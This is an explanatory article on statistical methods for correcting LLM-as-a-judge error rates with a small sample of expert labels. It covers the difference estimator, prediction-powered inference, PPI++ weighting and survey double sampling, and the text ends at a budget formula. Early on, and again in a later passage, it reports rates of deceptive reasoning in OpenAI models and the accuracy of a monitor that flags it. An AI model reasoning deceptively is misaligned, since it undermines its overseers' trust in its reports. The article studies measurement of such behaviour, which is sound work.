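# Statistically valid estimates from a few expert labels and many model judgments

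## What is being estimated, and why the judge's raw rate misleads

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having one language model grade the outputs of an AI system. Developers use it because they want to know how a system does across many thousands of outputs, and the people who can grade those outputs properly, such as lawyers, physicians or content-policy specialists, are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Model judges are also cheap. Those that Soumik (2026) tested in *Judging the Judges* cost roughly 0.1 to 1.5 cents per verdict, so 20,000 verdicts would cost about $20 to $300.

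Developers publish rates based on this kind of grading. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI had a monitor model read its systems' reasoning and estimated that about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking contained deceptive reasoning. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes most evaluation pipelines as either treating the judge's verdicts as the truth or trying to correct them with rules of thumb, such as asking several times and checking for consistency.

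A developer may have experts who can label a few hundred outputs and a model judge that can grade all of them but makes mistakes. A family of estimators, with roots that long predate language models, combines both sets of grades into one estimate of the error rate. On average, this estimate equals the rate the experts would find if they labeled every output, and it comes with a trustworthy margin of error.

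### The target, and what 400 expert labels give

Suppose a developer draws 20,400 outputs at random from everything an AI system produces. Experts label a random 400 of them, and the judge grades all 20,400. Y is the expert label on an output, with 1 for an error and 0 for no error, and F is the judge's verdict, coded the same way. (Many papers use 1 for "correct", which swaps the meanings of several terms below.) So n = 400 outputs have both Y and F, and the other N = 20,000 have only F.

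The developer wants to estimate the target rate θ, the share of all outputs that the experts would call errors if they labelled every one. In the example θ is 20%, though the developer cannot know this. This definition makes the experts the standard, so θ reflects any mistakes they make.

The obvious estimate is the share of errors among the 400 labelled outputs. Another random 400 would give a slightly different share, perhaps 18.5% one time and 21% the next, and most of the vocabulary of the subject describes how an estimate behaves over such repeated samples. Its bias is its average over repeated samples minus the target. An estimate with zero bias is unbiased, and the share of errors in a random sample is unbiased for θ. Its variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, which puts the spread back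 into percentage points. For a share in a random sample the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, so in the example:

variance = 0.20 × 0.80 / 400 = 0.0004

standard error = √0.0004 = 0.02, or 2.0 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here about ±3.9 points. If the 400 labels happen to show 20% errors, the interval is 16.1% to 23.9%. Coverage is how often an interval built this way contains the target over repeated samples. A valid 95% interval has coverage of about 95%.

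That baseline uses only the expert labels. A method that also uses the judge is worth using only if it brings the standard error below 2.0 points while maintaining coverage. More labels would also reduce the standard error, but only in proportion to the square root of n, so to halve the interval, the experts would have to label four times as many outputs, or 1,600.

### How the judge arrives at 30%

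Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of errors that the judge flags, 90% in the example. Specificity is the share of non-errors that it passes, 85% in the example. Applied to 1,000 typical outputs, they give these counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call it an error | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Experts call it no error | 120 | 680 | 800 |
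| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The raw judge rate, p, is the share of outputs that the judge flags. It is 30%, where the experts would report 20%. (The judge agrees with the experts on 86% of outputs, but an agreement rate lumps the two kinds of mistake together and so gives little warning of this.)

The general formula comes straight from the table. The judge's flags are the errors it catches plus its false alarms:

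p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ)

Subtracting θ leaves the bias:

p − θ = (1 − specificity)(1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity)θ

The first term is false alarms and the second is missed errors. In the example they are 12 points and 2 points, so the bias is +10 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) call the same expression judge bias in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. False alarms outnumber misses six to one here, mainly because there are four times as many good outputs as bad ones. The judge's error rates differ much less, since it wrongly flags 15% of good outputs and misses 10% of bad ones.

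This means that the bias is not a fixed property of the judge. Hold sensitivity and specificity at 90% and 85%, and vary the target rate:

| Target rate θ | Raw judge rate p | Bias (points) | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.75% | +14.75 | 6% |
| 5% | 18.75% | +13.75 | 24% |
| 20% | 30% | +10 | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 90% |
| 80% | 75% | −5 | 96% |

The bias changes sign where false alarms and misses cancel, at θ = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)], which is 0.15/0.25 or 60% for this judge. The judge overstates error rates below that point and understates those above it. The crossing point is lower for a judge whose miss rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. For example, the judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) catches 70% of errors and passes 90% of non-errors, so it overstates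 error rates below 25% and understates those above.

Developers of deployed systems mostly deal with the low violation rates at the top of the table. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy, so about one output in 2,100 would. A judge like the one in the example would flag 15% of such a system's outputs, and nearly every flag would be a false alarm. Much better judges have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tested judges on deliberately planted clinical faults, calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to real faults if 1% of cases were faulty, and 63% would if 5% were faulty.

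This also means that a developer cannot measure the bias once and keep subtracting it. Suppose the developer finds that the judge's rate is 10 points too high, then improves the system until θ is 5%. The judge now flags 18.75%. Subtracting 10 points gives 8.75%, which is closer to the true rate than the judge's figure but still nearly double it.

### More verdicts narrow the interval around the wrong number

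Averaging 20,000 verdicts reduces sampling error but does not remove the bias caused by the judge's mistakes. The standard error of the raw judge rate is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 20,000), about 0.3 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 29.4% to 30.6%. That interval is about a sixth as wide as the experts' interval, but its nearer end is more than nine points from the target.

Coverage gets worse as verdicts accumulate. With 100 verdicts, the interval around the raw rate is wide enough to contain the true rate of 20% in about 38% of samples. With 400 verdicts it does so in fewer than 1% of samples, and with 20,000 essentially never. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 judged outputs at each of 21 true rates, repeating this 10,000 times. The interval around the raw rate had near-zero coverage at all but a few of those rates, presumably the ones near the crossing point, where the bias is close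 to zero.

An error rate estimated from 16 expert labels alone has a standard error of 10 points, so on average it lands about as far from the target as the rate from the judge's 20,000 verdicts.

Checking that the judge gives the same verdict twice doesn't help either, because repeatability is evidence of low variance and doesn't rule out bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts barely change when they grade the same items again, but which strongly favour whichever answer is in a particular position.

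### Whether current judges still have the problem

Some biases found in earlier judges have weakened. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Soumik finds almost no position bias in five later judges, no more than 0.04 on a scale that runs to 1. But four of the five strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content, with scores of 0.40 to 0.76. A small check with two human annotators found a much weaker preference.

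The most useful evidence on error rates comes from studies in which experts and judges grade the same items. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three attorneys and three candidate judges grade 341 rubric items, each a single requirement that a legal answer must meet. The attorney majority marked 32.3% of the items as failed, compared with 33.7% for GPT-5.4, 39.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 39.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The counts of disagreement give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 85%, almost exactly those of the judge in the invented example. At a target rate of 32.3%, the formula gives the 7 points of bias that the study found. The items came from only 45 responses, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a larger gap on questions about statutes. The judge marked 37.9% of answers wrong,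 while human raters (two of the paper's authors) marked 28.0% wrong, even though judge and humans agreed on 88% of answers.

The direction of the error varies too. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-centred model Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, and ChatGPT did the reverse. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues found that four of five frontier judges were more lenient than native-speaker experts, by 2.0 to 6.6 points, and that GPT-5.4 was slightly stricter, though only one expert graded each response. Disagreement between judges can sometimes reveal an error even without human labels. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, Gemini flagged 9.7% of turns in crisis conversations as failures and Claude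 flagged 30.8%. The study had no human labels for these turns, but the two rates are 21.1 points apart, so at least one must be more than 10 points from the rate experts would have given.

Some judges' raw rates are close to the human rate. GPT-5.4 was within 1.4 points of the attorneys. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models' recall of little-known facts, and its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 1.44 points of human annotators on average over four models, though it was slightly generous to all four. OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning may be another case. AEI gives its precision, the share of flags that are real, as 81%, and its sensitivity as 84%. So for every 100 flags, 81 are real, and because those 81 are 84% of all real cases, there are about 96 real cases in total. False flags and missed cases nearly cancel, at least at the rate of deception where OpenAI measured them.

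So a strong judge may well have a small bias on a given task, but nobody can tell from its verdicts alone whether it does. In each of the cases where the bias was small, it took human labels to find out.

### Two questions for the 400 labels

The 400 outputs with both an expert label and a judge verdict contain the information the developer needs about the judge's mistakes. The developer has to work out how to use these outputs to remove the bias from the other 20,000 verdicts, and whether the corrected estimate is then more precise than one from the 400 labels alone. It may not be, because a correction estimated from 400 labels carries their sampling noise. With a poor enough judge, the corrected estimate can have a standard error above the 2.0 points obtained from the 400 labels alone.

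Precision depends most on the correlation between Y and F, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts' labels from one output to the next. It is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. In the example, the covariance is 0.18 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.12, the product of the standard deviations is √(0.16 × 0.21) ≈ 0.183, and the correlation is about 0.65. A judge can have a large bias and still be well correlated with the experts. The judge in the example overstates the error rate by half, but an output it flags has a 60% chance of being an error, compared with about 3% for an output it passes.

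## Correcting the judge's average with a random expert sample

The 400 labelled outputs are a random sample, so the judge's average error on them estimates its average error on all outputs. The developer can use this estimate to correct the judge's rate on the other 20,000.

### The difference estimator

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the judge's verdicts over the N outputs without expert labels.
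2. On each of the n labelled outputs, subtract the judge's verdict from the expert label, and average the results.
3. Add the two averages.

estimate = (average of F over N outputs) + (average of Y − F over n outputs)

Y − F is +1 when the judge misses an error, −1 when it raises a false alarm and 0 when it agrees with the experts. Suppose the judge flags 6,020 of the 20,000 outputs, or 30.1%. On the 400 labelled outputs, it misses 9 errors and raises 47 false alarms, so the average of Y − F is (9 − 47)/400, or −9.5 percentage points. Adding this to 30.1% gives an estimate of 20.6%. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator.

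The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines, where E means the average over repeated samples:

E[average of F over N outputs] = p

E[average of Y − F over n outputs] = θ − p

The sum is θ. The judge's raw rate p is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, however wrong it is. Sensitivity and specificity don't appear in it. If the developer replaced the judge with a coin flip, the estimate would still be right on average.

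It would also be very noisy, though, and the variance formula shows how noisy. The two averages come from different outputs, so they are independent and their variances add. The variance of an average of independent values is the variance of one value divided by how many there are. So:

variance = Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

In the example, the judge flags 30% of outputs, so Var(F) = 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. It disagrees with the experts on 14% of outputs (2% missed errors and 12% false alarms), so the average of (Y − F)² is 0.14. The average of Y − F is −0.10, which gives Var(Y − F) = 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. Then:

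variance = 0.21/20,000 + 0.13/400 = 0.0003355

standard error = √0.0003355 = 1.83 points

The 95% interval is therefore about ±3.6 points. The developer doesn't know the true variances but can estimate them from the same data. With the counts above, the interval runs from 17.0% to 24.2%.

The 400 labels alone gave ±3.9 points, so adding 20,000 verdicts narrowed the interval only slightly. The variance with labels alone (0.0004) is 1.19 times the variance of the corrected estimate, a ratio this literature calls the sample efficiency factor. Adding the verdicts reduces the variance about as much as adding 77 expert labels would. More verdicts would barely help, because 97% of the remaining variance comes from the 400 labelled outputs. Even with unlimited verdicts, the standard error would be 1.80 points.

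### When the correction is worse than ignoring the judge

When N is much larger than n, the first term of the variance hardly matters. The correction then beats the labels alone if Var(Y − F) is smaller than Var(Y), and loses to them if it is larger. Since

Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(Y, F),

the covariance between judge and experts has to exceed half of Var(F). In the example the covariance is 0.12 and half of Var(F) is 0.105, so this judge only just qualifies. Small changes to the judge or to the target rate make a large difference (n and N stay at 400 and 20,000):

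| Target rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Var(Y) | Var(Y − F) | Standard error, labels alone | Standard error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 0.160 | 0.060 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 90% | 85% | 0.160 | 0.130 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 90% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.160 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 50% | 90% | 85% | 0.250 | 0.124 | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| 5% | 90% | 85% | 0.048 | 0.129 | 1.09 | 1.81 |

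A five-point drop in specificity wipes out the gain. If a developer improves the system until only 5% of its outputs are errors, they would get a much better estimate by ignoring this judge, because the judge's false alarms would then vary far more than the expert labels do.

A large bias, by contrast, does not in itself make the corrected estimate less precise. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, give the extreme case of a model whose predictions are always too low by the same amount. The predictions could be far off, but Y − F never varies, so a handful of labels would correct them perfectly. With 0/1 verdicts, Var(Y − F) equals the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias, so at the same disagreement rate, a larger bias means a smaller variance. A judge that also disagrees with the experts on 14% of outputs, but with 7% missed errors and 7% false alarms, has exactly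 the right raw rate. Yet its corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.89 points, slightly worse than the 1.83 of the judge that is 10 points off. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) makes the related point that, for simulated survey answers, the precision of the corrected estimate depends on how hard the model's errors are to correct, which its accuracy doesn't measure.

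Real models do sometimes fall on the wrong side of the line. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had four language models predict how individual people would answer questions about diet, economics and politics, and corrected the averages with 100 human answers. They tried four ways of prompting or training the models on three questions. In all twelve combinations the plain correction gave a less precise estimate than the 100 human answers alone. On average it threw away between 32% and 43% of the effective sample size, so 100 answers did the work of roughly 57 to 68. The models were small and are now old, and guessing a stranger's opinion from demographic details is probably harder than grading an output on the page. But the result shows that the correction can be costly in practice. (Most of the loss is avoidable if the developer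 gives the judge's verdicts a weight λ below 1, which the next section explains.)

### Medians, slopes and the rectifier

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended the correction beyond averages to a wide class of statistics. The framework is still known by that name, usually shortened to PPI. They acknowledge that for averages it is the old difference estimator. They added a general method for working out what to correct when estimating other statistics.

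The recipe starts from the fact that many statistics are the value m at which some average comes to zero. For the mean, it is the average of m − Y. For the median, it is the share of values at or below m, minus one half. Call the quantity being averaged g. The rectifier is the amount by which the judge's mistakes distort that average:

rectifier at m = average of [g computed with Y − g computed with F] over the labelled outputs

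For each value of m on a fine grid, the developer averages g over the judge's verdicts on the N outputs and adds the rectifier. The confidence interval consists of the values of m for which this sum is within sampling error of zero.

Suppose the experts and the judge score the severity of each output on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, and the developer wants the median. To test a candidate value of 40, the developer computes the share of outputs scored at 40 or below. The judge's share is 62% across all 20,000 outputs. On the labelled outputs, the judge's share is 60% and the experts' is 45%, so the rectifier is −15 points and the corrected share is 47%. With 400 labels, the margin of error would be at least 3.5 points, so 47% is compatible with 50% and 40 stays in the interval for the median.

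Regression slopes can be corrected with a simple subtraction. To estimate how the error rate changes with answer length, the developer takes the slope of the judge's verdicts on length and subtracts the slope of the judge's mistakes (F − Y) on length. If the judge's flag rate rises by 4 points for every extra 100 words, but its excess over the real error rate on the labelled outputs rises by 3 points, the corrected slope is 1 point per 100 words. Most of the apparent effect of length then came from the judge over-flagging longer answers, which correcting the overall average would not have revealed.

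Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the framework on data with known true labels, most of which they hid. One test estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms, using labels from volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo 2 project and predictions from a computer-vision model. To show that the share was above 20%, the corrected estimate needed 189 human labels, 58% fewer than the 449 needed with human labels alone. Treating the model's predictions as the truth gave an interval that missed the real share. In five other applications, the reduction in human labels ranged from 15% for gene expression to 60% for protein structure.

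These savings don't count the labels used to train the models, as Zrnic and Candès (2023) point out in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Leaving those labels out is reasonable for an off-the-shelf model, which someone else has already trained, but it overstates the savings if the developer has to label data to get a usable judge.

### What the guarantee assumes

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about how accurate the judge is or what kind of mistakes it makes. They do make assumptions about where the data came from:

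- The labelled outputs are a random sample. In the basic version every output has the same chance of going to the experts, so nobody picks the interesting or the easy ones.
- The labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population, and it is the population whose error rate the developer wants to report.
- The judge is independent of both sets of outputs. In practice, the developer fixes the model, the prompt and the flagging threshold before looking at the labels, and the same judge grades all the outputs.

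The first two conditions make the average of Y − F on the labelled outputs an unbiased estimate of θ − p. A later section covers what happens when they fail. The interval also requires the outputs to be independent draws, and enough of them for the averages to be approximately normal. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed batch of outputs, where the experts label a uniformly random subset and the target is the error rate of the whole batch.

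### Using the same labels to tune the judge

Developers have good reason to break the last assumption on that list, because expert labels are the best material for improving a judge. They can train the judge on the labels, put some in its prompt as examples, or choose the prompt whose judgments match the labels most often. But a judge tuned on 400 labels makes fewer mistakes on those 400 outputs than on new ones, so a developer who uses the same labels to compute the correction underestimates both the correction and its variance.

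In the extreme case, the judge memorises the 400 labels and learns nothing else. Its measured error is then zero, and so is the correction. The estimate goes back to the raw 30%, with an interval of about ±0.6 points, so the expert labels have not fixed the original problem.

The simplest fix is to tune the judge on some of the labels and measure its mistakes on the rest, which leaves a smaller n for the correction. Ye and colleagues show that if the developer uses s of the n labels for tuning and N is very large, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from all n labels alone only if R² > s/n. Here R² is 1 − Var(Y − F)/Var(Y), computed for the tuned judge. In the example, tuning on 100 of the 400 labels would require an R² above 0.25, and the untuned judge's is 0.19. To beat the untuned judge corrected with all 400 labels, tuning would have to reduce Var(Y − F) from 0.13 to below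 about 0.098. Krsteski and colleagues found that with a fixed budget, most of the labels should go to the correction.

Zrnic and Candès avoid the split with a method they call cross-prediction. With 400 labels and ten folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled outputs at random into ten folds of 40.
2. Tune ten versions of the judge, each on the 360 labels outside one fold.
3. Have each version grade the 40 outputs in the fold it hasn't seen, and all 20,000 unlabelled outputs.
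4. Average the ten versions' verdicts over the unlabelled outputs, and add the average of Y − F over the 400 labelled ones, always using the verdict from the version that didn't train on that output.

Every label now serves for both tuning and correction. The estimate is unbiased because each version of the judge is corrected using outputs it wasn't tuned on, just as it wasn't tuned on any of the 20,000. The interval is harder to justify because the ten versions share most of their training data, so their mistakes are no longer independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that the usual kind of interval is still valid in large samples if the tuning is stable, meaning that with enough labels, versions tuned on different samples give nearly the same verdicts. They acknowledge that stability is hard to verify for a complex model, and rely on experiments to show that the intervals contain the true value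 about as often as they should.

One experiment estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and between 319 and 957 labels from field visits. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than splitting the labels or using only the labels, and coverage stayed close to the intended 90%. When Zrnic and Candès trained one model on all the labels and measured its errors on those same labels, the intervals were even narrower but contained the true figure less often than intended. Coverage moved closer to 90% as the number of labels grew.

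Folds have since become routine. For example, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses five folds to train the auxiliary model in its corrected regressions, so that the prediction for each text comes from a model that was not trained on that text's label.

However, they cannot make a judge useful when its verdicts carry little information. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by people who had worked in the relevant occupations. The workers found 61.1% of AI responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. A correction with folds removed almost all of the bias and had coverage of 92% to 98%. But the corrected estimates were typically no more precise than estimates from the workers' ratings alone, and their intervals were wider at every number of labels tested. Even after recalibration, the best judge's scores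 explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, which limits the possible reduction in standard error to about 4%. Each response had a single rating, so some of the unexplained variation is probably disagreement among the workers, which no judge could have predicted.

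## Weighting the judge by its correlation with the experts

The difference estimator gives the judge's verdicts full weight however noisy they are, so a poor judge can leave the developer with a worse estimate than the 400 expert labels alone would give. The developer can fix this by reducing that weight, and can work out from the data how much to reduce it.

### The judge as a control variate

A control variate is an easily measured quantity that is correlated with the one you want to estimate and whose average you know. The term comes from computer simulation, but the idea works for any random sample. If the control variate's average in the sample differs from its known average, the sample is unrepresentative in that respect by chance. The same chance error also shifts the sample's average of the quantity you want to estimate, and you can cancel part of that shift.

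In the previous section, the judge missed 9 errors and raised 47 false alarms on the 400 labelled outputs. If the experts found 78 errors among those outputs, or 19.5%, then the judge flagged 116 of them, or 29.0%, compared with 30.1% of the other 20,000. So the random draw included slightly too few outputs of the kind the judge flags. Such outputs are more often errors, so the experts' 19.5% is probably a little low.

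The developer raises it by some fraction λ of the shortfall:

estimate = (average of Y over n outputs) + λ × [(average of F over N outputs) − (average of F over n outputs)]

This is the experts' figure alone when λ = 0, and the difference estimator with its terms rearranged when λ = 1, which gives 19.5 + 1.1 = 20.6%, as before. But setting λ = 1 overcorrects, because a shortfall of 1.1 points in flags corresponds to a smaller shortfall in errors. In the example, about 60% of flagged outputs and about 3% of passed ones are errors, so replacing a passed output with a flagged one adds 0.57 errors on average. This suggests a λ of about 0.57 and an estimate of 20.1%.

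The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Over repeated samples, both averages of F have mean p, so the bracket has mean zero, and so does λ times the bracket.

### Deriving the best λ

The labelled and unlabelled outputs are independent, so the variance of the estimate is:

variance = Var(Y)/n + λ² Var(F)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, F)/n

The middle term is the noise that the judge's verdicts add, and the last term is the noise they cancel. The added noise grows with the square of λ and the cancelled noise only in proportion to λ, so there is a best value in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

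λ Var(F)(1/n + 1/N) = Cov(Y, F)/n

best λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) Var(F)]

In the example this is 0.12 / (1.02 × 0.21) = 0.56. Cov(Y, F)/Var(F) is the slope of the regression line of expert labels on judge verdicts, and with 0/1 verdicts it equals the 0.57 gap in error rates between flagged and passed outputs. The factor 1 + n/N lowers it slightly because the judge's average over 20,000 outputs is itself an estimate. (A developer who averages the verdicts over all 20,400 outputs should use the slope itself, and gets exactly the same answer.)

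Putting the best λ back into the variance gives:

variance = [Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between Y and F. In the example it is 0.655, so ρ² is 0.43. The variance is 0.0004 × 0.58 = 0.000232, and the standard error is 1.52 points. The 95% interval is about ±3.0 points, compared with ±3.9 from the labels alone and ±3.6 from the difference estimator. The sample efficiency factor is 1.72, so the 400 labels give the same precision as about 690 labels would without the judge. With the judge at full weight, they were equivalent to 477.

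Since ρ² can't be negative, the best λ never gives a larger variance than the labels alone. The next table returns to the judges from the previous section, all with a sensitivity of 90%:

| Target rate | Specificity | ρ² | Best λ | Standard error, labels alone | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 85% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.52 |
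| 20% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.74 | 2.50 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 5% | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 0.99 |

The last row shows the largest change. With a λ of 0.23, a judge that did harm at full weight becomes mildly useful.

In practice the developer doesn't know the true covariance, so they estimate λ from the labelled outputs. The counts above give a λ of 0.54, an estimate of 20.1% and an interval from 17.1% to 23.1%. The error in λ hardly matters with hundreds of labels, but it can matter with a few dozen, as a later section explains.

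### How much a correlation is worth

When N is much larger than n, the sample efficiency factor approaches a simple limit:

limiting factor = 1/(1 − ρ²)

For the judge in the example, the limit is 1.75, equivalent to 700 labels, so 20,000 verdicts already provide nearly all the gain possible with this judge. The factor rises slowly with correlation at first, then steeply. Each label is worth about 1.33 labels at a correlation of 0.5, 2 at 0.71, and 10 at 0.95.

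As with the difference estimator, adding a constant to every verdict does not change the estimate. Stretching the judge's scale now has no effect either, because λ shrinks to compensate. Even a judge that is usually wrong can help, because its correlation with the experts is negative. This makes λ negative too, so a flag counts as evidence that the output is fine.

Agreement with the experts is a poor guide to ρ. In the last two rows of the table, the judge agrees with the experts on 87.5% and 85% of outputs, but the labels are worth 2.24 times as much in one case and 1.21 times as much in the other. When only 5% of outputs are errors, most of a judge's agreement comes from passing good outputs.

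### Survey statisticians had it first

Survey statisticians have faced this problem for most of a century. In double sampling (also called two-phase sampling), they measure a cheap variable on a large sample and an expensive one on a smaller sample. The small sample is usually part of the large one, but *Double sampling*, a Statistics Canada article, notes that it needn't be. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed an early version in 1946 to deal with people who ignore questionnaires. They suggested contacting everyone in the sample by mail, then interviewing only a subsample of those who hadn't replied.

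The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the theory of double sampling in 1938. As Kono (1950), in *Note on the double sampling method*, describes it, Neyman used the cheap variable to sort units into classes:

1. Draw a large random sample, measure the cheap variable, and find the share of units in each class.
2. Measure the costly variable on a few units drawn at random from each class.
3. Average the class means, weighting each by its share of the large sample.

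A judge that gives 0/1 verdicts divides the outputs into two classes, flagged and passed. With the counts above, the experts found errors in 69 of the 116 flagged outputs (59.5%) and in 9 of the 284 passed ones (3.2%), and the judge flagged 30.1% of all 20,400 outputs. So the estimate is 0.301 × 59.5% + 0.699 × 3.2%, or 20.1%. This matches the weighted estimate because a regression line through two classes passes through both of their averages. The only difference from Neyman's method is that he fixed how many units to measure in each class, whereas here the random draw decided it.

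If the judge gives a graded score, the developer can sort the outputs into score bands. Kono calculated that, when both variables follow a normal distribution, eight bands with equal numbers of units keep 96% of ρ², and fourteen keep 99%.

Fitting a straight line instead of using bands gives the regression estimator. William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques*, first published in 1953, became the usual reference for it. For example, Ahmed and Bonham's *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation* combines direct measurements of biomass with cheaper indirect ones and refers readers to Cochran for the variance.

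Tenenbein (1970) came closest to the problem of the model judge. He considered two devices that sort items into two categories, an expensive one that is always right and a cheap one that is sometimes wrong. He derived the maximum likelihood estimate of the true proportion, which is the value that makes the observed counts most probable. This estimate is the two-class calculation above. He also worked out how many items to measure with each device for a given budget.

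Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the difference estimator in 1976. The 1992 textbook *Model Assisted Survey Sampling*, by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman, set out the generalized regression estimator (GREG), which allows several auxiliary variables and unequal chances of selection. "Model-assisted" means that the model's predictions improve precision, while the result's validity depends on the random sampling. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) compares the formulas. For an average, the weighted estimator of this section is GREG with the judge's verdict as the only auxiliary variable and λ as the regression coefficient.

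These methods are attractive for model judges because the interval is valid however bad the judge is. That guarantee is also old. Neyman had shown by 1934 that large random samples give valid intervals "whatever the unknown properties of the population" (quoted in *Sample survey theory and methods*).

Mozer does find that the two traditions define the target differently. Survey statisticians usually treat the population as a fixed list, whereas users of PPI treat the outputs as draws from an endless supply. If the developer wants the error rate of these particular 20,400 outputs, the judge's average over them has no sampling error, so the standard error is 1.50 points instead of 1.52. With samples of this size, the choice of target affects what the developer may claim more than it affects the width of the interval.

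### What PPI++ added

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the weight λ to prediction-powered inference (PPI) and called the choice of λ power tuning. For an average, this gives the existing regression estimator. The paper's contribution was to extend the weighting to the wider class of statistics that PPI covers, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression.

The previous section described such statistics as values at which the average of some quantity g is zero. When there is a single unknown value, the best λ has the same form as before, with g in place of the raw labels and verdicts:

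best λ = Cov(g computed with Y, g computed with F) / [(1 + n/N) Var(g computed with F)]

PPI++ also fixes a computational problem. The original PPI uses a grid of candidate values, which is manageable for a median but impractical for a regression with many coefficients. With ten coefficients and 100 candidate values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ points. PPI++ instead finds the best-fitting estimate directly and puts error bars around it. In large samples, at λ = 1, this gives essentially the same intervals as an idealised version of the grid. PPI++ can also give an interval for one coefficient without the extra width that the original method added to account for all the others.

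Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when λ is estimated from the data, the tuned estimate's variance approaches, as the sample grows, what it would be if the developer had known the best λ all along. In the limit, the tuned estimate is therefore at least as precise as the labels alone. In simulations, they drew true values from a normal distribution with variance 1, added noise to make 10,000 predictions, and compared the tuned intervals with those from using labels alone and from giving the predictions full weight. The tuned intervals were about the same as the full-weight intervals when the noise was small, and close to the labels-only intervals when it was large.

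In the intermediate case, the noise was as variable as the true values. Var(Y − F) then equals Var(Y), so giving the predictions full weight is no better than using the labels alone. But the correlation is still 0.71, and a λ of about 0.5 nearly halves the variance, which is equivalent to having almost twice as many labels. A developer who compared only full weight with labels alone would wrongly conclude that the predictions were useless.

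*PPI++* mentions the use of auxiliary data in surveys only briefly, and describes the techniques as limited to simple targets and as not using machine learning. The claim about machine learning is too strong, since Mozer notes that survey statisticians also use models such as random forests. Still, Mozer credits PPI with covering a wider range of targets, treating λ as an explicit choice, and offering software that is easier to use. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) accepts Mozer's equivalence and applies survey theory to models trained on some of the same labels used to correct them.

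### How many verdicts to buy for each label

So far n and N have been given, but a developer planning an evaluation can choose them. Let M be the number of outputs the judge grades, including the labelled ones, so M = n + N. The variance with the best λ can then be written as:

variance = Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M]

Expert labels alone reduce the part of the variance that the judge can't explain, and verdicts reduce the part it can. Murakami (1950), in *Some considerations on the ratio and regression estimates*, had this formula for double sampling and combined it with a simple budget, in which each label costs c_expert and each verdict costs c_judge:

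budget = c_expert × n + c_judge × M

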